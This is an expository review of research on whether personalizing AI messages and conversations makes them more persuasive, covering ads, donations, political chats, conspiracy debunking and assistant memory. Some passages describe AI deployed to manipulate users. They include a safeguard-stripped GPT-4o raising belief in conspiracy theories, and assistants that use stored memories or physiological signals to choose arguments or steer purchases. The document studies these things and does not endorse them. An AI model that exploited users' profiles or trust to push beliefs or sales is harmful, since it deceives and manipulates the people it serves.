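In *LLM-Generated Ads* (December 2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues first had 400 people compare ads by a language model with ads by human experts. Both kinds were written for particular personalities, with a focus on people high in openness or neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions). Participants saw the ads side by side and chose the AI's 51.1% of the time, not distinguishable from an even split.

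In the second experiment, with 800 people, the ads used appeals that are supposed to work on nearly everybody, such as citing an authority or mentioning short supplies, rather than appeals tailored to personality. Participants chose the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. The AI did best with appeals to authority, at 63.0%, and almost as well with ads that stressed how many other people liked the product. It kept its overall lead even though participants who correctly recognized an ad as AI-made were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose it.

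No participant chose between a personalized ad and a generic one, so these experiments don't show which kind works better. Each experiment compared an AI with human writers who had the same task. In the first, the AI was about as good as the human writers at writing for a personality type, and in the second it was better than they were at writing for everyone. The ads in the second experiment also used images, while the first tested text. To find out what the personality data added, Meguellati and colleagues would have had to compare an AI's personalized ad with the same AI's best generic one. What people prefer in a side-by-side test may also differ from what they would buy.

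### Two studies of donations

Caffier and colleagues did include the generic version, and they measured donations. In two experiments, 658 and 642 Americans each read six short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer research charities. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. They also rated each post and could click "Like" or "Dislike".

The sender knew four things about each participant: age, gender, whether they leaned left or right, and whether they were religious. With three age bands, this made 24 types of person. Two of the six posts were generic, two were written for the participant's type, and two were written for a type as different as possible. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would get two posts meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. A person wrote one post in each pair and GPT-4.5 wrote the other,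 and nobody told participants which was which.

Personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones in the first experiment, but they raised more in the second. The table shows the second experiment's results, with likes scored from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like).

| Measure | Generic | Personalized | Wrongly personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus donated, per post | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
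| Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7), AI posts | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7), human posts | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |
| Likes, AI posts | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Likes, human posts | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The gain of 2.6 percentage points amounts to about a quarter of a cent per post, but personalized posts raised nearly 25% more than generic ones.

Caffier and colleagues point to the human writers to explain why the effect appeared only in the second experiment. In the first experiment, 16 students and graduates with training in behavioral science wrote for all 24 types. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote for people like themselves, with a $10 prize for each of the ten most successful posts. This explanation is plausible for the human posts, but it can't explain any change in how the AI posts did, because the researchers used the same AI posts both times. They also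 didn't find that personalization raised donations significantly more for human writers than for the AI. With effects this small, some of the difference between the experiments may be due to chance.

All six posts appeared on one page and competed for the same 10 cents, so a personalized post could raise more by taking money from the others. The experiment shows how people divided their donations, but not whether personalization made them give more in total. If every charity personalized its appeals, their gains might cancel out.

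Participants rated the AI's personalized posts no more persuasive than its generic ones in either experiment, so a study that measured only ratings would have missed the gain in donations in the second. The sender had no direct information about why a participant would or wouldn't give to cancer research. Knowing that a participant had lost a parent to cancer, or distrusted large charities, might have helped more.

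### The cost of getting it wrong

In the shoe example, an assistant with unreliable labels did worse than one with no profile. The posts meant for the opposite type of person show roughly how large such losses are in practice.

In both experiments, participants rated the AI's wrongly personalized posts lower than its generic ones and liked them less. The same mistake hurt human-written posts much less, perhaps because the writers followed the profile less closely.

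With the figures from the second experiment, it is possible to work out how accurate a profile would have to be before personalizing beat sending everyone the generic post. Say the profile is right with probability a, and completely wrong otherwise. For likes on AI posts, personalizing pays if

0.68a + 0.46(1 − a) > 0.65

so a has to be above 86%. For the persuasiveness ratings of AI posts, even a perfect profile wouldn't be good enough. But for donations, the profile would need to be right only about 4% of the time, because wrongly personalized posts raised almost exactly as much as generic ones.

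In the first experiment, however, correctly personalized posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, while posts for the wrong type raised less than correctly personalized ones, by 3.8 percentage points of what people gave. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to send generic appeals if they doubt their data. This advice fits the likes, the ratings and the first experiment better than it fits the donations in the second.

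These estimates are rough, and they apply to messages that get all four details wrong. Real profiles are more likely to get only one wrong. Mistaking a man of 50 for a man of 60 would probably do less damage than also getting his religion and politics wrong, but neither experiment tested partial errors.

### Replies to hateful posts

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can write better counterspeech by using what the receiver has written. Counterspeech means replies that challenge hateful or abusive posts and try to restore a civil conversation.

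The researchers took 128 toxic comments from five political forums on Reddit and had Llama 2, a fairly small and now old language model, reply to each. The generic version received only the comment. Other versions also received the earlier messages in the thread, ten of the author's earlier comments, or both. Some had extra training on collections of counterspeech or ordinary Reddit conversations. The researchers chose seven versions for people to judge.

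Nearly 4,800 people then rated replies on five-point scales, including how likely each was to persuade the toxic commenter to come back in a more civil manner. The people who wrote the toxic comments never saw the replies, so the persuasion ratings are guesses about how they would react, and the study doesn't measure their attitudes or behavior.

About half of the raters saw only the comment and the reply. They rated the version with both the thread and the author's history as more adequate than the generic one and more likely to persuade the author. The other half also saw the context, and they rated only the version with the thread alone as clearly more likely to persuade the author. So it is hard to say how much the author's history added, especially since no raters judged a version that had the history without the thread or any extra training. The replies that used both the thread and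 the history were also about a third longer than the generic ones, which may have made them seem more thorough.

The four versions with extra training all did worse than the generic reply on nearly everything, although raters found them more human. One of them had the same information as the successful version, the thread and ten earlier comments, so the difference between those two came from the training. 91% of the trained version's replies showed no sign of trying to moderate the conversation, such as a request to the post's author or an appeal to a norm, while every reply from the version without extra training had at least one such sign. Cima and colleagues attribute this mainly to a training set full of rebuttals that argue with a post and never address the person who wrote it.

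Cima and colleagues also ranked the seven versions by computed measures, including how closely a reply's vocabulary and style resembled those of the person it addressed. This ranking had almost no relation to the judgments of raters without the context, and it was negatively related to the judgments of raters who had it. A developer relying on the automatic scores would therefore have chosen the wrong version. A reply that resembles a person's own writing won't necessarily change that person's behavior.

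Bär and colleagues sent replies to people who had written hateful posts, in a field experiment that Cima and colleagues summarize. Replies that a language model had fitted to the post could backfire and make the people who received them more toxic, while a generic warning reduced the number of hateful posts they went on to write. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because a warning about consequences may work better than an argument regardless of who receives it. A fairer test would have compared the generic warning with one that used what the sender knew about the recipient.

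## Experiments with personalized conversations

In a ten-minute conversation, a chatbot can learn a user's views by asking questions, and many users explain their views without being asked. A profile therefore helps only as much as it adds to what the chatbot can learn this way. In the largest experiments on political conversations, having a profile increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point.

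### The largest test

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a stance on the issue and explained their view in their own words. The model then argued for the stance using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. The conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

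The researchers tried three ways of personalizing these conversations:

- They added the participant's initial rating and explanation to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine other details, such as age, education, party and how important the issue was to them.
- They trained a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the best, sometimes with the same personal information and sometimes without it.

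Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 pp to the effect of a conversation, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 pp in any of the experiments. Since the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 pp, personalization contributed about a twentieth of that. Other changes to the chatbot mattered more:

| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods | 0.43 |
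| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |

Instructing the model to use facts required no extra resources and increased persuasion about five times as much as personalization did. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 pp of persuasion. At that rate, knowing the user's opinion and the reasons for it had about the same effect as one and a half more checkable claims. Training for persuasion had less consistent benefits, helping the open models a great deal but the commercial ones only slightly more than personalization did.

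Poor data can't easily explain the small gain. A rating of agreement is much closer to a prior than someone's age or party is, though it isn't exactly one, and the written explanation showed the model what the person found convincing. But the randomly assigned strategies may have limited personalization. A model instructed to tell stories had to do so even with someone whose explanation was full of statistics, so it could use what it knew about the person to choose its words and examples, but usually not its approach.

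People's starting opinions did predict how far they would move. Those who initially disagreed with the stance moved by 15.2 pp on average, partly because they had more room to move on the scale. Knowing people's opinions might therefore help a campaign far more in choosing whom to talk to than in deciding what to say.

### Where the 81% figure comes from

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans take part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another person, and the researchers assigned the sides at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing,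 but didn't tell it what the participant thought about the topic.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. Debating GPT-4 when it had the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with debating a human who didn't have them. The probability rises by a smaller percentage than the odds. If 30% of people sided with a human opponent after the debate, the odds would be 30 to 70, and an 81.2% increase would raise the share to 44%.

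That comparison both replaces the human with GPT-4 and adds the personal data. GPT-4 without the data had 21.9% higher odds of persuading people than the same human opponents, which would raise a 30% probability to 34%, although this difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 with the data had 48.7% higher odds of persuading people than GPT-4 without it (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%).

The original article described this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (2026). If the personal data made no difference, a gap this large would still turn up about 7% of the time. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the experiment can neither establish that the data helped nor rule out a large benefit.

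Human debaters were not measurably more persuasive when given the same six facts. Salvi and colleagues point out that the debaters had to read and use the facts under a time limit. GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had the facts, so any benefit probably came from its choice of arguments.

If the benefit is real, two features of the debates may have made it larger than in the UK experiments. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of arguments mattered more than it would for a model that can make 25 claims and is likely to include a good one even without personal data. Participants also argued for an assigned side, so the version of GPT-4 without personal data could learn little about their beliefs from what they wrote.

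### When the user explains their concerns first

An experiment on genetically modified food gave the generic chatbot a much better chance to learn what users believed. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China began by telling a chatbot built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 what concerned them about such food. They then asked it one to five more questions. In three of the four groups, the chatbot's hidden instructions also described the user's demographics, how risky the user thought the food was, or both.

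Attitudes improved in every group, from an average of 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much more they improved with each kind of personalization than with the generic chatbot.

| What the chatbot knew in advance | Extra improvement (7-point scale) | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.060 | 1.0 |
| Risk perception | 0.107 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.193 | 3.2 |

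Only the last figure is statistically significant. Xi and colleagues conclude that personalization works when it combines superficial details with deeper ones, because neither is specific enough alone. The data support this only weakly. The separate gains from demographics and risk perception add up to 0.167, close to the gain from using both, and each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.17, so the data fit equally well with the idea that each detail helps a little. The 95% interval for the combined version runs from about 0.3 to 6.2 pp, which includes the 0.43 pp from the UK experiments.

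The researchers also report that the combination mainly helped the 257 people who were less worried about the food at the start. Their extra improvement was 0.263, compared with 0.157 for the other 556, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because the worried participants had the most to say in their opening message, and the generic chatbot could respond to that just as well.

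### What the generic chatbot learns anyway

Experiments like these compare a chatbot that knows something about the user in advance with one that has to find it out during the conversation. They measure how much it helps to have the information from the start, which can be much less than the advantage over a chatbot that never learns it.

In the earlier shoe shop example, knowing each runner's type raises sales from 47.5% to 62.1%, a gain of 14.6 percentage points. If runners chat openly about their doubts, an assistant without a profile can tell doubtful runners from hopeful ones 90% of the time by the time it makes its recommendation. It then sells to 58.3% of runners. If researchers gave it a perfect profile, sales would rise by only 3.8 percentage points.

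A profile adds less when users are more candid. Participants in a survey experiment have little reason to hide their opinions, whereas a hopeful runner can get franker advice by sounding doubtful. A profile might therefore add more outside experiments, if a chatbot's users are guarded. It also adds more when the conversation is short or the chatbot has to make its best argument in the opening message.

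To measure the full persuasive value of knowing a user's beliefs, researchers would need a chatbot that learns nothing about the user during the conversation. They could show participants replies that the chatbot wrote for someone else, but the conversation would soon become very odd. Controlling what participants reveal to the chatbot is more practical.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, such as the safety of language models and how fast they develop. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. If the target learns a particular two of those four, it will choose the persuader's proposal, but if it learns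 all four, it will choose a different one, so the persuader has to know which to leave out.

The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in half of the games, and had to find out by asking in the other half. At first, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and responded only to facts. In later experiments, the targets were people who either played a role with assigned preferences or acted on their own preferences. The table shows how often o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, succeeded.

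| Target | Had to find out | Knew in advance | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 59 |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% | 15 |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 51 |

Advance knowledge raised the success rate against the bot by 59 percentage points, more than a hundred times the gain in the UK experiments, although choosing a proposal in a game is a very different outcome from moving along a scale of agreement. Knowledge matters in the game because giving one fact too many can lose it. In a political conversation, an irrelevant fact does little harm, so a model can supply many facts.

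With people in assigned roles, the difference shrank to 15 points, which could be chance. Human targets sometimes volunteered the information o3 needed, but this can't be the main reason the difference shrank. Moore and colleagues checked how the bot would have responded to the same facts, and found that o3 would have won it over in only 2% of the games in which it had to find out about the target, and 17% of those in which it knew in advance. So o3 still chose its facts better when it knew the target, but people often went along with it even when it chose badly. One reason is that people who were indifferent between two proposals could pick the one the persuader wanted, while the bot always stuck with its original choice.

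The 51-point difference for people with their own preferences is based on very few conversations (17 successes out of 18 versus 10 out of 23). The researchers had also dropped more than half of the games, mostly because the target's initial choice didn't match the preferences they had inferred from a survey. When they relaxed this rule, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The game also shows that a chatbot that can talk to users doesn't necessarily learn about them. When o3 had to find out about a bot target, it asked nearly five questions per game, but then revealed more than five facts, often including ones it should have kept back. Human persuaders asked the bot more questions, revealed about half as many facts and succeeded 29% of the time. With human targets, o3 hardly asked anything. An earlier study with the same game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning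 Theory of Mind?* (2025), found that models asked about everything they needed to know in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. Models that are better at asking questions would need a user profile less.

### Answering people's own reasons

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether addressing a person's particular beliefs makes an AI more persuasive, because two people who doubt the official account of the same event may have quite different reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory each had described. Belief fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. Pennycook said in a press release carried by Neuroscience News that earlier debunking attempts had to guess what people believed, while the AI could respond to the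 evidence each person gave.

This suggests that tailoring was important, but the comparison group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, so the 20% isn't the effect of tailoring alone. The model clearly needed some knowledge of the user, since it couldn't argue against a theory without knowing whether the person doubted, say, the moon landing or the official account of 9/11. But the experiment can't show how much the model gained from also knowing the person's reasons. The models in the UK political experiments always knew the topic, so their gain of 0.43 pp didn't include the benefit of knowing it.

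*Just the facts* describes a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The conversations still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when the AI said openly that it wanted to change people's minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to argue without presenting any counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a further experiment, with 955 people, in which the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. So the effect depends on the facts rather than on people believing the source is an AI, but a good set of facts about the theory might have worked nearly as well as facts chosen for the individual.

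Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some discussed their theory with an AI that tried to talk them out of it, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to an AI about something else. Compared with the unrelated chat, discussing the theory reduced belief by 7.0 points out of 100 in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so the list alone accounted for a reduction of only about one point in each experiment.

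The list was a weak comparison, however, because besides not being tailored to the reader, it didn't argue for anything and readers couldn't question it. A persuasive essay against the most common theories would have been a fairer generic message. There is also slight evidence that fitting the argument to the person's own theory wasn't crucial. Relative to the unrelated chat, the conversations lowered agreement with a general statement that there was a cover-up or conspiracy by 7.0 and 7.5 points, the same as for the theories people had described in their own words. But rebutting someone's particular theory could well make them doubt conspiracies about the event in general.

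Very little was known about Trump's attacker when the first of these experiments took place, so the AI used less factual argument than in conversations about older theories. It more often stressed how much was still uncertain or asked people what would change their minds. It persuaded them about as well as in the Kirk experiment, where more facts were available. A chatbot can therefore still persuade people when facts are scarce, though not when it is banned from using counterevidence.

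The same kind of conversation can also spread false beliefs. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. An ordinary GPT-4o did almost as well in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still reduced belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. The success of the debunking conversations therefore can't be explained by their being on the side of the truth, and someone who wants to mislead people can also use whatever tailoring adds.

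### Conversation against a single message

If learning about the user helps a model persuade, a conversation should persuade better than a message that the same model writes in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.9 pp more than a 200-word message by the same model, and that the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 pp. For both models, the message moved opinion by about 7 pp and the conversation by a little over 10.

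These differences of 2.9 to 3.6 pp combine the effect of what the model learned about the user with other effects of conversation. A nine-minute conversation holds people's attention much longer than 200 words do, gives the model room for more facts, lets participants clear up what they don't understand, and makes them put their own thoughts into words. Learning about the user could account for most of the differences or almost none.

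The number of facts probably explains only part of the difference. Conversations in the UK experiments contained 5.6 checkable claims on average. At 0.30 pp per claim, these would explain only 1.7 pp of the difference even if the written messages had contained none. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model, and the 0.30 figure comes from a correlation. Learning about the user may therefore explain some of the difference, but this estimate doesn't prove that it does.

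The same experiments also suggest that trying to learn a user's views during the conversation can make a model less persuasive. One of the eight strategies was *deep canvassing*, in which the model first draws out the user's views at length and only then makes its case. It persuaded people significantly less than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, most likely because listening left fewer turns for arguing. A profile would give the model much of the same knowledge without using up any turns, but personalization added only 0.43 pp.

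Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, didn't find that conversation persuaded people more than written messages did. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on what schools teach about controversial topics. GPT-4 either wrote people a generic message, wrote a message tailored to their demographics and politics, argued with them for six turns, or held a *motivational interview*, in which it asked questions that might lead them to reconsider for themselves. Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The interview tended to do worst, and on immigration it had no clear effect.

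The six-turn argument should have been more persuasive than the generic message, because it combined a conversation with knowledge of the participant's background. Neither the conversation nor the background information produced a visible gain, which counts against both. The experiment can't separate their effects, because no group argued with a GPT-4 that lacked the background information.

Even the generic message made some use of participants' beliefs. GPT-4 always argued against the view they had expressed at the start, so someone who wanted less immigration got a message in favor of more. A sender who didn't know each person's opinion would have sent many people arguments for what they already thought. Argyle and colleagues therefore use "customization" to mean the gain from knowing someone's background as well as which side they are on.

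Their experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 pp between the four approaches. The results therefore cast doubt on the large gains that campaign consultants hope for, but a gain of 0.43 pp would have been too small to detect reliably. Halving the detectable difference requires four times as many participants, so detecting a gain that small would have taken roughly 12 to 22 times as many people. The failure to find a benefit is thus consistent with the small one in the UK experiments.

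The two results on conversation are harder to reconcile, because a difference of 3 pp should have been detectable. But the conversations differed in several ways. In the UK experiments, one of the eight strategies was an instruction to give facts and evidence, which accounted for about a fifth of the effect of the conversations that used it. Argyle and colleagues kept their conversations short and told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens argue. They also found that the core arguments in the conversations were much the same as those in the generic messages. If conversations persuade mainly by fitting in more material, a conversation that adds no new arguments should do no better than a message.

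### Reading the user's body

A chatbot can also learn from signals that users don't know they are sending. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements after every turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

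Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, they shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. They moved in its direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without. The extra shift amounts to 9.5 percentage points, about 20 times the gain from personalization in the UK experiments, but the 95% interval is wide, from 1 to 18 percentage points, because there were so few participants.

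Unlike a profile of prior beliefs, signals like these show how a person is reacting to an argument. They could be valuable even in a long conversation, since a user may never say that a point was convincing. But it isn't clear that the signals made the chatbot that received them more persuasive. That chatbot also had instructions to infer the user's emotional state and adjust its tone, and the other chatbot had neither. It also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might have made it more persuasive regardless of the user's heart rate.

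Wei and colleagues had tested the signals and the instructions separately, but only by asking four judges whether the replies seemed adapted to the user's emotions. The judges thought so in nearly every case when the model had both, in 15% of cases when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the signals. This shows that the combination changed what the model wrote, but not that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. The researchers could test whether accurate signals matter by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's measurements.

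## What AI memory holds and what it does to users

In most of the experiments above, researchers collected a profile and gave it to the chatbot. An assistant with memory builds its own profile from what people tell it while they plan holidays, fix spreadsheets or ask about a rash. Most users probably aren't thinking about how their words could later help to persuade them, so they have less reason to be guarded than the hopeful runner who benefits from sounding doubtful.

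Memory could make an assistant more persuasive in two ways. It could help the assistant choose what to say, and the value of knowing measures this benefit. It could also make users trust the assistant more, so they give its evidence more weight. Even a small increase in trust can change a decision. Ana, who moves only halfway to the correct posterior (an α of 0.5), would buy the air purifier only if the evidence justified certainty. If talking to an assistant that remembered her raised her α to 0.6, she would buy it if the evidence justified 87% confidence, and three favorable laboratory reports would be enough for that.

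### How assistants remember

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Memory is a system outside the model that stores information about the user and adds some of it to the prompt, the text the model uses to write a reply. The main assistants now combine several ways of doing this.

The simplest form of AI memory is a list of saved facts. ChatGPT's memory began this way in April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. ChatGPT added to the list during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The entry stayed unchanged even after the trip.

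In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that picks out useful details from past chats without the user asking. Since June 2026, a more capable version has kept an overall picture of the user up to date, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one once the date has passed. By September this version had replaced the list as the default, as Zaman and Hoque note in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), although users can switch back.

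Retrieval systems instead search old conversations for passages related to the current one and add only those to the prompt. Claude does this for paying users, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude also saves separate topics as people chat, such as their job, their projects and the people in their lives. Saving topics is on by default for personal accounts.

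Assistants can also read users' other accounts. In January 2026, Woodward announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that users could link Gemini to other Google services. These include Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube, and users have to opt in. ChatGPT can also use connected apps such as Gmail. An inbox may hold receipts, medical appointments and arguments with relatives that the user would never think to mention to an assistant.

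Since November 2026, Gemini has had a page where users can read, correct and delete part of what it remembers, as Keverenge reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026). The page's categories include important relationships, professional background, travel and devices, according to Emirates 24|7's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026). Officially, only adults in the US with a paid plan can use the page, but Keverenge's outlet found it working on a free account outside the US.

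ChatGPT has a similar summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it can leave out details that the assistant may still use. The list of sources sometimes shown under a reply may also be incomplete. If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT brings the subject up less often, but OpenAI doesn't delete the chat or email it came from. Users who want to allow for how an assistant picks its arguments, like the wary users in the ski resort example, therefore can't be sure what information it bases its choice on.

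What an assistant stores also depends on its maker's rules. Claude doesn't save information about topics such as users' health, religion or politics unless they choose otherwise. This keeps some of the details most useful for political persuasion out of its saved memory, though it can still respond to what users say in the current conversation.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT's list of saved facts contained. They recruited 80 regular users, mainly in Europe and the US, who obtained a copy of their ChatGPT data under EU data protection law and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the users, about 32 each.

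ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without any request that the researchers could detect. They looked for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that" in the message before each memory, so they may have missed requests phrased differently. But Zaman and Hoque found almost the same share, 95%, in 7,051 memories stored for 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a search that covered several languages and allowed for typing errors.

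Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the contents of the memories. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data, as EU law defines the term, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. It labeled 7% as containing data in the categories that the law protects most strictly, such as health. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o agreed with human labelers only 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time.

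Psychological information appeared in 52% of the memories. GPT-4o sorted these memories by the kind of mental state they described, and its labels matched the human ones much better here, at 93%. A memory could belong to more than one category.

| Mental state | Share of psychological memories | Share of all memories |
|---|---|---|
| Desires (preferences, wishes, goals) | 73% | 38% |
| Intentions | 16% | 8% |
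| Emotions | 14% | 7% |
| Beliefs (including values and self-image) | 11% | 6% |
| Knowledge | 7% | 4% |
| Perceptions and experiences | 7% | 4% |
| Understanding of non-literal language | 2% | 1% |

The memories were mostly faithful to what users had written. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had said, and another 14% as following logically from it. It classified 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably right, but the user could have been making a playlist for somebody else.

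A memory can also match what the user said but be wrong a month later. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT recorded passing complaints as lasting traits, for instance by noting a cough as something the user "experiences". They classed 41% of the memories in their data as health disclosures. That figure is probably too high, because their own scoring found no personal health data in 82% of the memories. Most of the supposed disclosures were details such as age, gender and occupation.

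Both studies cover the old list of saved facts. Outsiders know much less about its replacement, because the data users can export no longer seems to include the memories. The new system can use whole conversations, which contain far more than the list did. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, nearly 21,000 messages had not led to a saved memory. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reword any of these messages that revealed something personal, it reworded 61% of the nearly 21,000.

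### How useful the memories would be to a persuader

The saved memories contained about 12 desires per user but fewer than two beliefs. An entry about someone's values or self-image may be unrelated to the claim a persuader wants them to accept.

Suppose an assistant has saved that hay fever keeps Ana awake and that she badly wants to sleep better. It could reasonably guess that relief is worth £300 to her, which puts her threshold for buying the £120 purifier at a 40% chance that it works. But the saved facts don't show how likely she thinks it is to work. If she gives evidence its full weight, one favorable laboratory report is enough to persuade her from a prior of 20%, but she needs two if her prior is 10%.

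Knowing a user's desires is more useful when people want different things, as with the mystery boxes of books. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for a flash system. ChatGPT offers a general checklist without memory, but names one product to buy when its memory includes the photographer's camera, housing and flash units.

That advice helps the photographer, and it would help a shop just as much. A shop could also use the same memory to decide which of several compatible products to leave out, if another one earned it more. The list of the user's desires is the same in both cases, so whether the user gains or loses depends on the sender's goal.

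Few saved memories describe how someone reasons, but some come close. One recorded that the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because they couldn't easily see their doctors and were short of money. Dash and colleagues list it as an example of a belief. A persuader would find it most useful as a sign that this person gives the assistant's claims a lot of weight and has few other sources to check them against.

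An assistant could learn more about how a user reasons from past conversations than from a list of facts about them. For example, if someone dropped an objection whenever the assistant cited research, a model with access to those chats could detect the pattern. It is unclear whether current systems record such patterns, because the categories in the study cover what people want and think, but not how they respond to arguments.

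### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Google DeepMind tested whether memory makes people more receptive to an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days about their relationships, including topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The first retained nothing about the participant from one day to the next. The second received a summary of the earlier conversations, as an assistant with memory would. The third received a summary of a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand, covering personality, values, politics, work, hobbies and major life events. The researchers instructed the second and third chatbots to use this information subtly, without announcing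 it.

The trial studied chatbots that gave advice. It can show whether people are more willing to listen to a chatbot that knows about them, but not how much a deliberate persuader could gain by using the same information, because no chatbot had a position to argue for or a product to sell. The table gives the difference between each personalized chatbot and the one without personalization, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary.

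| Outcome | Memory | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over five days | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Uptake of its advice, first day | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Self-reported disclosure | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Regret | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Only three of these differences are statistically significant: the two for advice on the first day and the one for plausible suggestions in the memory group. All three come from exploratory analyses in which the researchers examined many outcomes without correcting for their number, so a few such differences could appear by chance.

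People who talked to the personalized chatbots were less receptive to advice at first. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive when it seems to know you before you know it. That could explain the result for the questionnaire group, but the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. It differed from the unpersonalized chatbot only in its instructions, which the researchers also mention as a possible cause. Both personalized chatbots had the same instructions, so these could explain most of the difference in both groups.

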